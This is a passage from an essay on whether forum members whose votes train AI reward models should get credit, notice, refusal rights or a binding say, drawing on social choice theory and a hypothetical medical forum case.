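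On this view, the public's claim to a say grows as a model becomes harder to avoid. Steingrüber and Baum don't think public participation is always the best remedy. A government could instead make sure people can choose among models with different rules. They suggest combining expert judgment with public input and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

### Counting votes already involves a choice

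Giving more people a say doesn't settle how to combine what they say. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three answers from a chatbot:

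| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff removes C because it has the fewest first places, and passes its six votes to those voters' next choices. A then beats B 12 to 11.

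A third method, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so each answer loses to one of the others. The method resolves this by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, which puts B first. The three methods have now produced three different winners from the same 23 people's votes.

Some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, according to Conitzer and colleagues. One of its faults is that adding a near-copy of an option can change the result. Similarly, if two forum members post almost the same good answer and readers split their upvotes between the two posts, a worse answer can finish ahead of both. The developer's training pairs will then rank the worse answer higher.

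Every method has such faults. In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only way to combine rankings into a group ranking that meets a short list of reasonable conditions is to let one person's preferences always prevail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later work proving that common alignment methods break desirable rules of this kind in certain circumstances.

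A developer who trains on net votes has decided whose preferences count, even if nobody at the company saw it that way. Conitzer and colleagues would start from the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system will affect, and choose people who represent it. They would also make the method of combining judgments explicit so that others can inspect it. A forum's voters are a different group from the stakeholder population, and the rule for counting their votes was designed to sort posts on a web page.

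### The case for leaving members out

Defenders of the current practice can point out that vote totals were public and, on Stack Exchange, part of an openly licensed archive. They can argue that people who contribute in public can't later choose their readers. The licence adds little support to this argument, since voters probably had nothing to license. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article about automated copying, argues that public availability shouldn't give the people who copy data "a free pass".

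Defenders still have a good practical point that if every new use of public data required fresh permission, historians and social scientists would lose access along with AI companies. That old votes are already public is therefore a strong reason not to let members withdraw them, but a much weaker reason to deny members a say over votes the platform hasn't yet released.

A separate objection is that each member contributes almost nothing. This rules out a large payment or a veto for each voter, but not collective power for people who together supplied millions of judgments. A single ballot rarely changes a national election either, yet citizens still get a vote. They get it because they have to live under the result, though, not because their ballots are valuable, which weakens the argument that people should have a say because they contributed.

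The voters are also unrepresentative, so giving them power over a general chatbot would let an unusual group influence everyone else. The chatbot's users or the public have a more plausible claim to decide how it behaves.

If a developer considers members too unusual to consult, the members can reply that they must also be too unusual to imitate. This reply works if the developer treats votes as a guide to what people in general want, but not if the developer uses them as evidence of which answers are correct. Expert programmers, for example, can recognise working code even if they don't resemble the public.

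Condorcet's jury theorem offers a mathematical argument for trusting a crowd on such questions. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and they all judge independently, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Forum voters influence one another, so the real gain is smaller. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, as Steingrüber and Baum note, so it offers little support for using programmers' votes to decide how a chatbot should comfort someone.

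Perhaps the most serious objection to giving members a veto is that it would restrict access to shared knowledge and favour rich developers. A large company can negotiate with a forum, pay for access or hire people to make new comparisons, and it may already hold an old copy of the archive. A university laboratory often has none of these options. If thousands of voters each had to agree, only companies with enough lawyers and time would get permission.

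Members could argue that platforms have already closed much of this data without giving them any power. Reddit sells access at prices few researchers could afford, and the Stack Exchange strikers wanted the archive to stay open. A binding vote there could have kept the data more open, though other communities might choose differently. Member control is most likely to restrict access when individuals hold vetoes or when members can sell to the highest bidder. A community could avoid much of this restriction by setting conditions that don't depend on wealth, such as free access for anyone who publishes the resulting model.

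Finally, developers remain answerable for what their models do, so they need the power to change those models, even against the voters' wishes. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that forum members upvoted similar advice.

This is a strong reason not to let voters control a model's behaviour directly, but it doesn't justify denying them a say over whether the developer gets their votes. A hospital is responsible for how it treats patients, but it still needs donors' permission before it takes their blood.

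### Which reasons support which powers

People who agree that members deserve "a say" may want quite different things:

| Reason for a say | Power it supports | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Members made something valuable | Credit or a share of the income | Voters, authors and moderators together |
| The votes moved to another setting | Notice and a chance to refuse | Each voter |
| A community interprets its own norms | A binding say over releasing the data | The forum's members |
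| The model affects people | A public process about the model's rules | Users and others the model affects |

A platform or developer can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. If Reddit spent its licensing income on better tools for moderators, members would get something in return for their contribution, but they would still have no way to refuse the use of their votes. A developer that surveys the public about its model's rules doesn't give r/AskHistorians any power over its voting record.

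Refusal and notice have drawbacks too. Once people know that their votes train a model, some may vote to steer it. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of someone who would honestly rate a response 3 out of 10 but expects two others to give it 6. By rating it 0 instead, that person lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. A developer can discourage this tactic by using the median, or middle rating, which stays at 6. Forums count upvotes and downvotes instead of ratings, but their members could exaggerate in a similar way by downvoting answers they merely like less.

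A binding say is the hardest of these powers to design. In 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if 30 per cent of active users, or 60 million people, took part. About 600,000 voted, or 0.3 per cent of active users. The threshold was so high that the vote was in practice only advisory. Frey and Schneider don't know whether non-voters were lazy, hadn't heard about the vote or disliked both options.

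A forum could set a lower threshold, but a small group might then decide for everyone. Frey and Schneider suggest other methods, including elections, randomly chosen juries and letting members delegate their votes to people they trust. They also warn that formal voting can lead a community to neglect the slower work of reaching agreement, and that people may try to manipulate the votes. A jury that hears from both sides seems better suited to a data deal than a vote of all members, because most members won't read the contract.

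The public process should focus more on the model's rules than on forum votes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes that people can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than annotators' scattered choices. A user can object to a rule about medical advice, but can't do much with a list of 15 million preference pairs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) adds that such a process should be fair, inclusive, and detailed enough to guide a developer. Broad agreement that a chatbot should be "helpful" would not be detailed enough.

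### A medical advice forum

An imaginary case shows how these claims conflict. Patients and a few doctors answer questions on a medical advice forum and vote on each other's replies. A developer offers to pay the platform for the posts and votes, which it would use to train a reward model for a health chatbot. The platform needs the money. Some members are pleased that their experience could help more people, and others are angry because they voted to support fellow patients, not a company. Future patients want a chatbot that gives safe advice and don't much care whose votes trained it.

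The platform should first tell members about the offer, including what the developer wants to build. Nissenbaum's discussion of health care gives a practical reason for this. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Forum members with the same fear could stop asking embarrassing questions, and the forum would then fail at its purpose.

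Nissenbaum also accepts that health officials may sometimes override a patient's wishes, for example to trace an infectious disease. The developer would have a weaker case if it argued that a better health chatbot is a comparable benefit, because officials tracing an outbreak need information about particular patients, while the developer has other ways to train its model.

Each member should therefore be able to refuse. The platform can subtract objectors' votes before it passes on the totals. Suppose a reply urging someone to see a doctor has 30 upvotes and a reply recommending a home remedy has 26. If eight of the first reply's voters refuse and two of the second's do, the totals become 22 and 24, and the home remedy becomes the preferred reply in the training pair. That change would be bad for future patients. If people with a stigmatised illness refuse more often than others, the model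 will also learn less from the people who know that illness best.

Members as a group should decide whether the platform may release the data. A jury of patients and doctors from the forum could question the developer, and the platform would agree in advance not to sign without the jury's approval. The platform should also keep the right to refuse, since it runs the site and has legal duties to its users. Even if the jury approves, individual members should be able to withhold their own data, because a majority should not sell what a minority disclosed about its health. If the deal goes ahead, some of the fee should go to the forum, perhaps to pay for medical checks on popular answers.

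None of this gives members authority over the finished chatbot. They may have upvoted a reply because it was kind, or because its author had recovered from the same illness, and neither reason shows that the advice is safe. Doctors should have more influence than members over questions such as drug doses. A representative group of patients should help write the rules on matters such as tone, privacy and how firmly the chatbot urges someone to seek care. The developer should test the chatbot and be accountable for it. If a health service later makes the chatbot the only way to get an appointment, patients will have a much stronger claim to a binding say over those rules.

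If the jury says no, the developer can still pay patients and doctors to compare answers written for the purpose. That would cost more, but it would probably produce better training data than old votes, so future patients would lose little. A forum for a rare disease is a harder case because its members know things that few doctors do, and a refusal could deprive future patients of help they can't get elsewhere. But many of those patients will have the same disease as the members, who have more reason than the platform or the developer to take those patients' needs seriously.
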